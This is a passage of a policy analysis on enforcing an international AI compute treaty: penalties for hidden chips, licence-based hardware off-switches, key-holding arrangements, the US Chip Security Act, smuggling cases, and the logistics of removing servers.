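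Under general international law, taking chips would be a countermeasure, which the International Law Commission describes as "inducement, not punishment". Article 53 requires states to end countermeasures as soon as the violator has met its obligations. The state with 10,000 hidden chips would do this by declaring them, moving them into a monitored facility, ending any forbidden work and repairing the harm. Article 30 can also require guarantees that the breach will not recur, which might justify holding the chips for some months while inspectors install better monitoring, but would hardly justify holding them for three years.

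A rule that only restores compliance gives a state little to lose by hiding chips. To see how large a loss would deter it, let *p* be the chance that inspectors find a hidden site, *G* what the state gains if they don't, and *L* what it loses, beyond the site's benefits, if they do. Hiding pays on average when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*.

If inspectors find half of all hidden sites, the loss from the penalty must be at least equal to the gain from cheating. If they find one in five, the loss must be at least four times the gain. Confiscating only the hidden chips may not be enough, because a state that hid them presumably expected them to be worth more than their price.

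Governments don't weigh gains and losses this precisely, and a state caught breaking the treaty would lose trust and trade as well as hardware. Still, if drafters want the loss to continue after a state complies, the treaty or the Security Council has to authorize it. The treaty should also treat a state that admits a violation more leniently than one that is caught. Otherwise, a state that had missed its deadline might reasonably keep quiet, since it would face the same confiscation either way.

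### What remains after the chips are gone

Taking the hardware does not take back what the state has already made with it. A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations per weight for each piece of text processed, or token. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 2.4 trillion tokens would then need

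6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is the MIRI draft's ceiling. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes. It fits on a memory stick, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it abroad in under two minutes. Inspectors may find the chips and never learn how many copies exist.

The engineers also keep what they learned. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. With a similar improvement, about 1,400 chips could do the work of the original 10,000. The state might also buy or make replacements, unless an embargo stops it.

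But weights can't be used without hardware. Suppose a month of training at the hidden site produced a model with 450 billion weights. Stored at one byte per weight, the model would fit in the memory of one server with eight H100s. The full site could run 1,250 such servers, while a 16-chip cluster, the largest the draft leaves unmonitored, could run two. Repeating the month of training on 16 chips would take about 52 years.

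This reply holds well for large-scale use and large new training runs, but less well for a model that is dangerous even when only a few copies are running. Two servers can answer many requests at once, and a state might run several small clusters in different places. One such cluster could refine the model with 1% of the original computation in only about six months. Scher and colleagues accept that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, a treaty must control the running of models as well as their training. Their draft focuses on stopping training because controls on use would be more invasive. Chip penalties are therefore most useful before a forbidden run has finished.

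### Matching the measure to the breach

The table compares the four measures and applies them to three breaches. Disabling here means withholding an operating licence, custody means powering chips off and sealing them in place, and removal means taking them to a supervised facility. The times are rough estimates.

| | Disabling | Custody on site | Removal | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours to weeks, depending on when the licence expires | About a day after inspectors enter | Weeks | Days to weeks |
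| Reversibility | High | High | Falls as chips age | None |
| Completeness | Only chips with a working lock | All chips found, while the seals hold | All chips found | All chips found, for good |
| Host state's help | None | Entry to the site | Entry, labour and transport | Entry and labour, unless others use force |
| Harm to bystanders | Customers lose service | Customers lose service | Owners and customers face a long interruption | Owners lose their property |
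| Late declaration | Rarely needed | A few days, while inspectors check past use | Only if routine rules require it | No |
| 10,000 hidden chips | Use on declared chips if the state refuses entry | First step | Main penalty | Only if the treaty or Security Council allows it |
| Forbidden training run | At once, where possible | At once, including data storage | After the run has stopped | Only if the treaty or Security Council allows it |

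The late declaration is the mildest case because the breach of the reporting duty ends when the state reports. Inspectors still need to know what the chips were used for before then. A site of this size that ran unseen for 60 days could have performed about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 50 times the training ceiling. A short power-off under the treaty's monitoring clause gives inspectors time to check. If they find a forbidden run in the logs, the state has committed a more serious breach than late reporting.

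Sealing the hidden chips comes before removing them because it is faster and preserves the evidence. A clause that the state accepted when it joined the treaty should set how long the chips are held. If the state refuses entry, the other parties can withhold licences for an equal amount of its declared capacity, assuming those chips have a suitable lock. That assumption is optimistic for now, because Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

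When a forbidden training run is under way, the power has to be cut before anyone argues about ownership, and the demand to stop can be sent at the same time. Training software regularly saves its progress, so anyone who keeps the storage drives can resume the run elsewhere from the last saved copy. Inspectors should seal the drives along with the chips. If the host state is not the violator, the quickest lawful step may be to call the host government, which can order its grid operator to disconnect the building.

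## Switching chips off

Disconnecting a data centre from the grid may not stop it, because most large sites keep diesel generators with fuel for a day or two. With 48 hours of fuel, the example site could perform

48 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is enough to take a new training run past the treaty's ceiling. Someone therefore has to go in and shut the machines down, or the chips have to stop by themselves.

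### Cutting the power

Inspectors who can enter the building can switch off its chips without special technology. The site's staff stop the running jobs, open the breakers that feed each row of servers, and disconnect the generators and batteries. The inspectors then lock the breakers open, or unplug the servers and put numbered seals on the connectors. The owner could restart the chips within hours.

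Confirming that the chips stay off is harder. Large facilities already meter their electricity, and Ansari rates power monitoring as usable today for coarse detection. Because the chips should draw no power at all, it hardly matters here that a meter can't distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation, or that nobody has published a study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

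Small loads are a bigger problem. The example site uses about 10 MW, or roughly 1 kW per chip with cooling. Suppose the operator says lights, pumps and alarms need 200 kW during the shutdown, but secretly runs 200 of the H100s on that power. Those chips would perform 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and reach the ceiling in about 58 days. A single meter at the site entrance is therefore enough for a pause of a few days. For a longer pause, inspectors would want a meter on every row as well as the seals.

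Outsiders could also check for heat to see whether chips are switched off. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres, and the same images could show whether a known one has stayed cold. They would probably detect 10,000 running chips but miss 200.

Cutting the power to chips keeps them off only as long as the state cooperates. If the state expels the inspectors, it can turn the power back on the same day. North Korea similarly restarted a frozen reactor within weeks of expelling inspectors at the end of 2002. Sensors that report abroad would at least alert outsiders, though the state could cut their connection too. An off-switch on the chip is attractive because the chip stays off unless someone outside the state lets it run.

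### Why an expiring licence works better than a stop signal

If the off-switch is a command sent over the internet, a violator can defeat it by unplugging a cable. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that are shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

Petrie's design reverses the default. It works like the pedal that stops a train when the driver no longer presses it. The chip runs only if it has recently received permission, so the authoriser (whoever grants permission) can stop it by doing nothing. The process has five steps:

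1. The chip starts up with a usage allowance of zero and can't do useful work.
2. It generates a long random number, called a nonce, for one-time use. The owner passes the number to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The chip checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the chip halts.

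The one-time number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie proposes 128-bit numbers, which have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a repeat is practically impossible.

The authoriser signs each licence with a private key, which it keeps secret. The chip contains only the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them, so taking the chip apart wouldn't help anyone forge a licence.

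The chip doesn't have to be online to be licensed. The owner could carry the numbers out on a storage drive and bring the licences back the same way, which Petrie suggests as a fallback when networks fail. Disconnecting the chip wouldn't help a violator, because a chip that receives no messages receives no licences.

The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip restarts. If the host government cut power to a site with such chips and its generators ran out of fuel, the chips would not work again until they received new licences, even if the power soon came back.

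### How much work a licence should allow

The simplest operating licence would expire after a fixed time. That is risky for a treaty with a low ceiling on training. If the 10,000 chips in the example had licences for one week, they could perform

10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

before the licences lapsed. The other parties could refuse to renew on the day they discovered a forbidden run, and it might still finish at six times the ceiling.

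A shorter period would help with this site, but faster chips would do more in the same time. It is better to count operations, as Petrie's allowance does. If the whole site may perform no more than one run at the ceiling, each chip gets

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 10,000 chips = 10²⁰ FLOP.

A newer chip would use up this allowance sooner but would not do any more work with it. The authoriser still has to know how many chips can work together, because 100,000 chips with the same allowance could perform ten such runs.

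| Allowance per chip | How long it lasts at full speed | Most that 10,000 chips could do |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.8 hours | 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 28 hours | 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling |
| 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1 week | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the ceiling |

Even an allowance of 10²⁰ is generous, because a run may be nearly complete when the other parties find out about it. Smaller allowances would stop the run sooner, but they would also make lawful users more vulnerable to breakdowns. With an allowance of 10¹⁹, a three-hour failure of the authoriser's computers would stop every busy chip it licenses. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to allow time to repair a broken connection. That is sensible for preventing theft, but under a treaty like the MIRI draft it would let a large site do far too much computing before its licences expired.

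The counter also measures only the number of operations, not their purpose. A data centre that runs chatbots uses up its allowance as fast as one that trains a forbidden model, so an honest operator would need a new licence almost every day. A violator could spread a training run over several licences and save its progress in between. The allowance therefore limits only how much a violator can do between checks, and inspections or other monitoring are needed to establish what the chips were used for.

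An operator might also save up operations by leaving licensed chips idle. An expiry date on the licence would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not set back. More simply, the authoriser could refuse a new licence until it has evidence that the chip has used most of the old one.

### Three places to put the lock

The quickest design uses firmware, the software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. In a 2024 paper, Petrie proposed a firmware update that would make existing chips require licences. Petrie estimated that the update could be ready within about a year for chips that can check that firmware is genuine, block a return to older versions and keep some data in protected memory. Public documents suggested that the H100 had all three features.

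Of the three designs, only firmware might work on chips already in use, but the owner has to install it. A treaty could require owners to install it on declared chips and have inspectors check. But a state with 10,000 hidden H100s would leave the old firmware in place. Petrie also warns in a later paper that firmware locks may not withstand a skilled physical attack, because an attacker who defeats one critical part defeats the whole lock.

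A more ambitious design adds a second processor to control the AI chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call this a guarantee processor in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It sits with the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and can inspect the data and instructions that pass in and out, so it can enforce narrower rules than "run" or "stop". For instance, it could require a valid licence only for computations above a certain size. A penalty would then halt large training runs but let hospital software keep running, which would make it much easier to defend as proportionate.

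The guarantee processor would also block the chip if the owner failed to install regular updates. Petrie and colleagues give an example interval of three months between updates. The example site could perform nearly 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, almost 80 times the ceiling, so the update rule would take effect too slowly to work as a penalty. Petrie and colleagues would make the interval adjustable, but a shorter one would presumably arrive in an update, so a state that had stopped installing updates would keep the old interval. The treaty would need to set a short interval from the start or use separate licences.

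If someone breaks into the enclosure, the chip erases its secret keys. The designers could also make it destroy itself by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues insist that nobody should be able to trigger this response remotely. This matters for a treaty because a hacker or a hostile government could otherwise permanently destroy chips that it was only supposed to be able to pause.

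Ansari sees two weaknesses in the design. The guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and nobody has published figures for how much checking all of the chip's traffic would slow it down.

Petrie's 2025 design avoids the single point of failure by putting thousands of tiny locks, called security blocks, on the chip. Each block generates its own numbers, checks its own licences and keeps its own allowance. It also performs a small but essential part of the chip's normal work, such as some additions or data routing. If its allowance runs out, that work stops and the chip's results become useless. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

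The blocks take up surprisingly little space. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates and accounts for most of the 40,000 or so transistors in a block. For 10,000 blocks,

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

of the transistors in an H100. The paperwork is manageable too. If each block needed two licences a day, the example site would need 200 million a day. At 64 bytes per signature, they come to about 13 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

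Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on one chip, some using different cryptography and some using none, so that a single mathematical breakthrough would not unlock them all. This precaution has looked wiser since AI systems began finding weaknesses in cryptographic schemes in 2026.

How well the blocks would hold up against a government is uncertain. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and the example site has 10,000. But the main opponent Petrie has in mind is a secret private project with about $1 billion. A state that openly tries to unlock its chips would be harder to stop, since it may employ people who helped design them and can work on the problem for years. The other parties could count on the blocks to delay such a state, but not to hold forever.

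Ansari argues that treaty hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals are, rather than to be unbreakable. That works while a state still wants to look honest. Once it has decided to defy the treaty, other states learn little from evidence of tampering, and the penalty depends on how hard the lock on the chips is to break.

### Who holds the signing keys

Whoever holds the private key decides which chips run, so choosing the key-holder is as political as choosing who votes on the treaty's council. Petrie leaves the choice of key-holder open, mentioning domestic regulators or a group of countries. Petrie and colleagues likewise say that anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the guarantee processor's rules.

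A single state could act fastest. If the United States held the only key for chips designed by American companies, it could switch off a violator's chips the same day without asking anyone. But it could also use the key in a trade dispute, and it could keep its own chips running after breaking the treaty. Few other countries would accept this arrangement if they had an alternative.

Several states could share the power by requiring more than one signature on each licence. Suppose that five parties each hold a key and that a licence needs three signatures. Three refusals then stop the chips, because only two possible signatures remain. A violator that holds a key needs two friends to keep running. In general, with *n* key-holders and *m* required signatures, it takes

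*n* − *m* + 1

refusals to stop the chips. If all five had to sign, any one of them could shut down everybody's chips. If one signature were enough, a violator with a key could license itself.

The United States and China would probably each insist that no licence be valid without its signature. Either could then stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. This resembles the mutual kill switches that Scher and colleagues left out of their draft, except that the chips would work again once both governments signed. The arrangement would avoid a problem in the MIRI draft, where an accused member of the Executive Council can veto a ruling against itself, because the accused would need its rival's signature to keep its chips running. However, an ordinary quarrel between the two governments could stop data centres in both countries.

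An international body could issue licences under rules the parties agreed in advance, such as automatically renewing the licence for every declared chip unless inspectors report a problem. This would keep licences out of most political disputes. The obvious candidate under the MIRI draft is the Coalition Technical Body, but either Council member can veto its decisions. The treaty would have to specify whether a member can veto the issue of a licence or only a refusal. A veto over refusals would let a violator on the Council keep its own chips running, while a veto over licences would let either member shut chips down by blocking their renewal.

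Keys can also be lost or stolen. A thief with enough keys could license any chip, and if every copy of the keys were destroyed, the chips would stop for good. Petrie would store encrypted backups in several countries and limit the damage from a theft by using different keys for different batches of chips. In Petrie's main design, the public keys are part of the circuit, so nobody can alter them after manufacture. This also makes it hard to replace a stolen key or add a new treaty member's key on chips already sold.

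If the authoriser withholds licences from only one state, that state could still get them through a friendly government. A purely random number doesn't identify the chip that generated it, so the friendly government could submit the violator's numbers as its own. The authoriser might notice that the friendly government was requesting more licences than its declared chips needed. It could detect this more reliably if each number included the chip's identity, as in one of Petrie's alternative blocks, and if it had a reliable register of where every chip was.

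### How soon chips could have off-switches

Ansari rates hardware on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. Both of Petrie's hardware designs depend on counting operations on the chip, which Ansari rates as requiring research and development. The technique is plausible in theory, but as of April 2026 nobody had shown a working prototype.

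Some of the necessary parts already exist. According to research by the US think tank RAND, cited by Ansari, Nvidia's H100 has counters that track its operations, memory use and power. But Nvidia built them for finding faults, and the operator can access them through the firmware. They would help a regulator supervise a cooperative cloud company, but would be poor evidence against a government that wanted to hide a training run.

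Onni Aarne and colleagues estimate that off-switches would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be widely adopted, assuming that leading chip companies do the work. If the companies started in January 2027, off-switches would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. AI could shorten the design work but would do less to speed up the replacement of tens of millions of chips.

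Until then, most chips in use will have no lock, or only a firmware lock that their owners agreed to install. That includes the 10,000 H100-equivalents in the example, so the other parties could at most withhold licences from the state's declared chips.

Off-switches would be much more effective if every new chip left the factory locked. A smuggled chip would then be useless without a licence, so a state with 10,000 of them in a secret building could not train anything. This is probably the best argument for off-switches, which would do more to prevent hidden sites than to punish them.

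A state that makes its own chips could leave the lock out, or build in a secret way around it. The treaty would have to let outsiders check the design and the factory. Petrie suggests taking a random sample of finished chips apart and comparing them with the approved plans. If 1% of a large batch had been altered, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

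At 2025 prices, the 300 chips would cost about $9 million. But this works only on chips that the state presents for inspection. A secret production line could make unlocked chips that never enter the sample, and the other parties would again have to search for hidden buildings.

### Machines that makers have disabled from afar

Remote disabling is fairly common outside the AI industry. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could remotely disable its extreme-ultraviolet machines in Taiwan if China invaded. There is no public record of ASML doing so. The company is in an unusually strong position because nobody else makes these machines and they need its regular maintenance and spare parts. An invader that managed to restart one would struggle to keep it working.

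ASML can threaten to disable its machines by withholding service, but AI chips need far less servicing from their maker. An H100 can run for years without a visit from Nvidia, so a similar threat against chips requires a built-in lock.

A remote lock can keep thieves from using a machine, at least at first, even if the owner can't recover it. In spring 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. CNN reported that some of it travelled more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves found that the machines had been locked remotely and wouldn't start. The dealer could track the machines by GPS but couldn't get them back. A contact of the dealer said that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the machines would be valuable even as spare parts.

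Both companies could rely on a connection to the machines or on years of dependence on their maker. The operator of a secret data centre would leave its chips with no outside connection, which is why Petrie's design doesn't need one. The tractors also suggest that disabled equipment keeps some value, so a treaty might eventually have to provide for collecting locked chips to stop their owner from selling the parts or trying to break the lock.

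Locks that only the manufacturer knows about can also fail because outsiders discover them and get around them. In Poland in 2022, several trains made by the company Newag would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired three security researchers, who got the trains running again in a matter of months without Newag's help. They found code that seemed to lock trains that had spent time in competitors' workshops. The discovery caused a scandal, and Newag denied having put the code there. For chips, this favours a published design that rival states have examined and that stays secure even when everyone knows how it works.

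### Objections from Nvidia and China

Nvidia, the company whose chips would matter most, opposes off-switches. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips did not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. Reber argued that a built-in switch creates a single weakness that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip of 1993, a US government scheme for encrypted telephones with a spare key for the authorities. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the public never adopted it. Reber accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

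Nvidia has a commercial interest in this question, since foreign customers may avoid a chip that Washington can turn off, but its security argument still deserves an answer. In the main design, Petrie's blocks keep no secrets on the chip, and requiring several signatures would prevent one thief or one government from issuing licences. These measures protect better against forged licences than against withheld ones. An attacker who disrupted the authoriser for long enough could stop a large share of the world's AI chips at once, including those in hospitals and power companies. Longer licences reduce this danger but also give a violator more time.

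China objected as a buyer of chips. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

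A treaty could meet part of China's concern by giving it a key and letting its engineers inspect the design. It could less easily remove the fear that the United States would withhold its signature in a war over Taiwan, when China would most want its data centres to work. China's rational response to that fear would be to make its own chips without a lock, which could make off-switches ineffective unless the treaty also covered Chinese factories.

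### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, is the closest any government has come to requiring controls on exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that it had approved the bill on 26 March, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42 to 0. Congressional leaders then considered adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

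The Chip Security Act is mainly about finding out where chips are. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible measures, and estimates the cost to the government at $12 million through 2031. One kind of tracker measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server at a known location. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a quick response proves the chip is nearby.

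*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version of the bill offered in June for the House defence bill, states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. This version would also not apply to chips inside the United States.

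Under this wording, the Act neither requires nor prohibits disabling chips. The same section preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under existing export law. The Act also orders a study of possible improvements, which may cover any method the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A Secretary who wanted to study off-switches might include them there. Earlier wording, still visible in the U.S. House of Representatives' marked-up *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), explicitly listed ways to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips among the subjects for study. The June 2026 text doesn't mention them.

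According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected even to the tracking rules, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could of course comply. Nvidia did not comment. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US audits.

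In early December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and two other chip bills on 3 December. According to Faisal, Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach them to the defence bill. Congress had not yet held its final vote on the package. Beijing had denounced the plan in July, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

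If the Chip Security Act passes, its effects will come slowly. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department would have a year to introduce the basic requirements, and that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. The checks could also be periodic audits, which smugglers could prepare for if the dates were predictable.

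The Act would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported chip it covers. Rehman would make this record compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. The record would also give a licensing body much of the register it needs to tell a violator's chips from everyone else's. But it would omit chips inside the United States, and China would be very unlikely to accept a register that listed its chips but not America's.

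## Counting and removing chips when the host state cooperates

Few AI chips have a lock that works against their own operator, so a penalty meant to last will usually involve removing the chips from the site. This is easiest when the host state agrees, perhaps because a company hid the chips from the government too, or because the government wants sanctions to end. The other parties still have to believe that the removed chips are real and that none stayed behind.

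### From a frozen site to a signed receipt

The host state first has to stop anything from leaving. Police close the loading docks, customs officers hold the operator's outgoing freight, and inspectors put cameras on the doors. They need to act quickly because a few people with a lift can take a server out of its rack in under an hour. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, because neither needs new technology. The host state should also secure purchase orders, repair logs and electricity bills, which are easier to destroy than servers.

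Inspectors next count the chips. Every H100 has a serial number, which they can read from a label or through software and compare with the treaty's register, the maker's sales records and customs declarations. Undeclared chips won't be in the register, so the sales records matter most. These records show who bought each chip and what else was in the same order. For example, 10,000 serial numbers might lead inspectors to another 2,000 chips that the same middleman bought.

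A serial-number label is weak evidence by itself that the right server is present. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American maker of AI servers, with diverting servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they set up thousands of non-working replicas for inspection after the real servers had gone. Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers on a visit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Before a US government inspection that December, a surveillance camera filmed two brokers using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the replicas. One of the two, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro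 contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

A replica can't compute, so inspectors should make every chip do some work. An H100 can sign a random number with its built-in secret key, and Nvidia's certificates let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip. A short calculation that takes a real H100 a known time would confirm that the chip still works. Both tests need electricity, which conflicts with the aim of switching everything off at once. A reasonable compromise is to shut down the whole site, remove the storage drives, and then restart one rack at a time with its outside network cables unplugged.

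Testing a sample would save little. Suppose that two of the 1,250 eight-chip servers in the example site are replicas, so that 16 real chips are somewhere else. If inspectors test 970 servers at random, the chance that they miss both replicas is about

((1,250 − 970) ÷ 1,250)² ≈ 5%.

To be 95% sure of catching even one, inspectors would have to test more than three-quarters of the servers. Since someone has to unplug every server anyway, inspectors might as well test them all.

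Technicians can then disconnect each server, slide it onto a lift and pack it in a padded box with a numbered seal. The drives travel separately under their own seals. A chip's working memory loses its contents without power, so most of the operator's secrets are on the drives, and an owner may object less to having the chips out of its sight.

Police escort the convoy, with an inspector in one of the vehicles. At the destination, the receiving officer checks the seals and signs a receipt that lists every serial number. The owner needs a copy to claim the hardware or its value later, and the treaty body needs one to update its register.

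### Who does the work

Four kinds of people could carry out these steps, and none of them is suited to all of them.

| Step | Host's police or customs | International inspectors | Maker's technicians | Foreign government's team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Can lawfully close gates and hold freight | Can watch exits and install cameras | Little use | Needs the host's permission to stop anyone |
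| Count | Can demand invoices and question staff, but outsiders may doubt their figures | Most credible to other states | Best at telling real chips from replicas | Credible mainly to its own government |
| Disconnect and pack | Need technical help | Too few people | Fastest, with least damage | Able, if it brings specialists |
| Escort | Control the roads | Check seals on the way | Little use | Can supply aircraft or ships |
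| Receipt | Sign for the host | Sign as witnesses | Can record the hardware's condition | Signs if it takes the chips abroad |

International inspectors usually watch while the host's officials act, because only the host has police powers on its territory, and governments more readily admit observers than foreigners who give orders to local companies. This also limits the treaty body's liability. It may have to pay for a server that an inspector drops, and one with eight H100s costs roughly a quarter of a million dollars.

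Inspectors are also scarce. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has around 300 inspectors for the whole world. A body of that size could send ten people to supervise a removal, but not a hundred to lift servers. Inspectors who only supervise also don't have to certify their own work.

This arrangement is weak because the host's crew knows the building and the inspectors don't. The crew could pack chips slowly in one hall while colleagues emptied another, so inspectors would want every hall sealed except the one where people are working.

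The maker's technicians may not be neutral either. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two Super Micro employees, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Someone other than the technicians who identify and handle the hardware should keep the list of chips.

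### What police and customs recover today

National authorities already seize AI chips, though under export-control and customs law. They have been most successful at seizing hardware that had not yet left their territory.

The largest US recovery with published figures came from Operation Gatekeeper. The Department of Justice's December 2025 release, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, says Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu pleaded guilty. Court documents cited in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* put the number at more than 7,000 chips. Commerce Department investigators seized one shipment in Atlanta. At a New Jersey warehouse, an undercover agent watched workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of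 a nonexistent company.

The United States seized assets worth over $50 million in the wider investigation. The announcement describes these as chips in its subheading but as "Nvidia technologies and cash" in its text, so the value of the hardware is unclear. At the average price of about $23,000 per chip, $50 million would buy around 2,200 chips. The authorities therefore recovered at most about 31% of what Hsu's group handled, and probably less, since some of the seizures may have come from other defendants.

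In the Super Micro case, the supposed buyer, a company in Southeast Asia, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. At $250,000 each, that would be about 2,000 servers, more than the entire example site holds. The Justice Department's announcement of the charges does not mention any recovered servers.

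The clearest count comes from Taiwan, where 74 of the 130 servers in the August case reached China and 56 stayed in Taiwan, a recovery rate of 43%. Of the 74, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. In an earlier raid, prosecutors had the coast guard search 12 homes, offices and other sites, where investigators seized 50 servers, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*.

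Even these rates overstate the police's success, because they cover only schemes that somebody discovered. Discovery can also come late. In October 2026, US agents arrested Greg Lui, a California dealer, for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The alleged shipments dated from 2023 and 2024 (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). By the time of the arrest, anyone who had the servers could have used them for two years.

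Transit countries sometimes do better because they can intercept the goods. Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers worth over $12 million in a free-trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport on 15 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*.

Police also need a domestic offence to act on. The Korea Times (2026) reported that Taiwanese prosecutors noted that breaking the US restrictions is not in itself a crime in Taiwan. Their case concerns the smuggling and the false information behind it. A state that joins a chip treaty would have to make it a crime to hold an undeclared cluster. Otherwise its police might find 10,000 chips with valid invoices and have no power to stop the owner from moving them. Whether the owner later loses title to the chips is a separate question of forfeiture law.

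### Moving 1,250 servers

None of the recoveries with a published server count involved more than 56 servers. The example site has 1,250, which an ordinary freight company could still move easily.

Nvidia's own eight-chip server, the DGX H100, weighs about 130 kg, or 170 kg in its packaging. It is 36 cm high, 48 cm wide and 90 cm long. The full load would weigh

1,250 × 170 kg ≈ 213 tonnes.

With padding and a small pallet, each box might measure 1.2 by 0.8 by 0.7 metres, so the load would fill

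1,250 × 0.67 m³ ≈ 840 m³,

or about a third of an Olympic swimming pool. The boxes take up a lot of room for their weight, so floor space usually runs out first.

| Transport | Servers per load | Loads needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry, boxes in one layer | 33 | 38 |
| Lorry, boxes stacked two high | 66 | 19 |
| C-17 military transport, 18 pallets with 10 boxes each | 180 | 7 |
| Boeing 747-8 freighter, about 137 tonnes | About 800 by weight | 2 |

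At 2025 prices, each of the 19 lorries would carry about $16 million of hardware, so the convoy would need guards even in a friendly country.

Packing would take longer than driving. If a team of four needs 45 minutes to test, disconnect, box and seal a server, it would finish 13 in a ten-hour day. Ten teams would finish 130 a day and clear the site in about ten days. Doubling the number of teams might not halve the time, because aisles, lifts and loading docks would get crowded.

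The chips should be off throughout, except during the tests. If the operator kept the remaining servers running while the teams worked through the building, the computation done at the site in those ten days would still exceed four times the treaty's ceiling.

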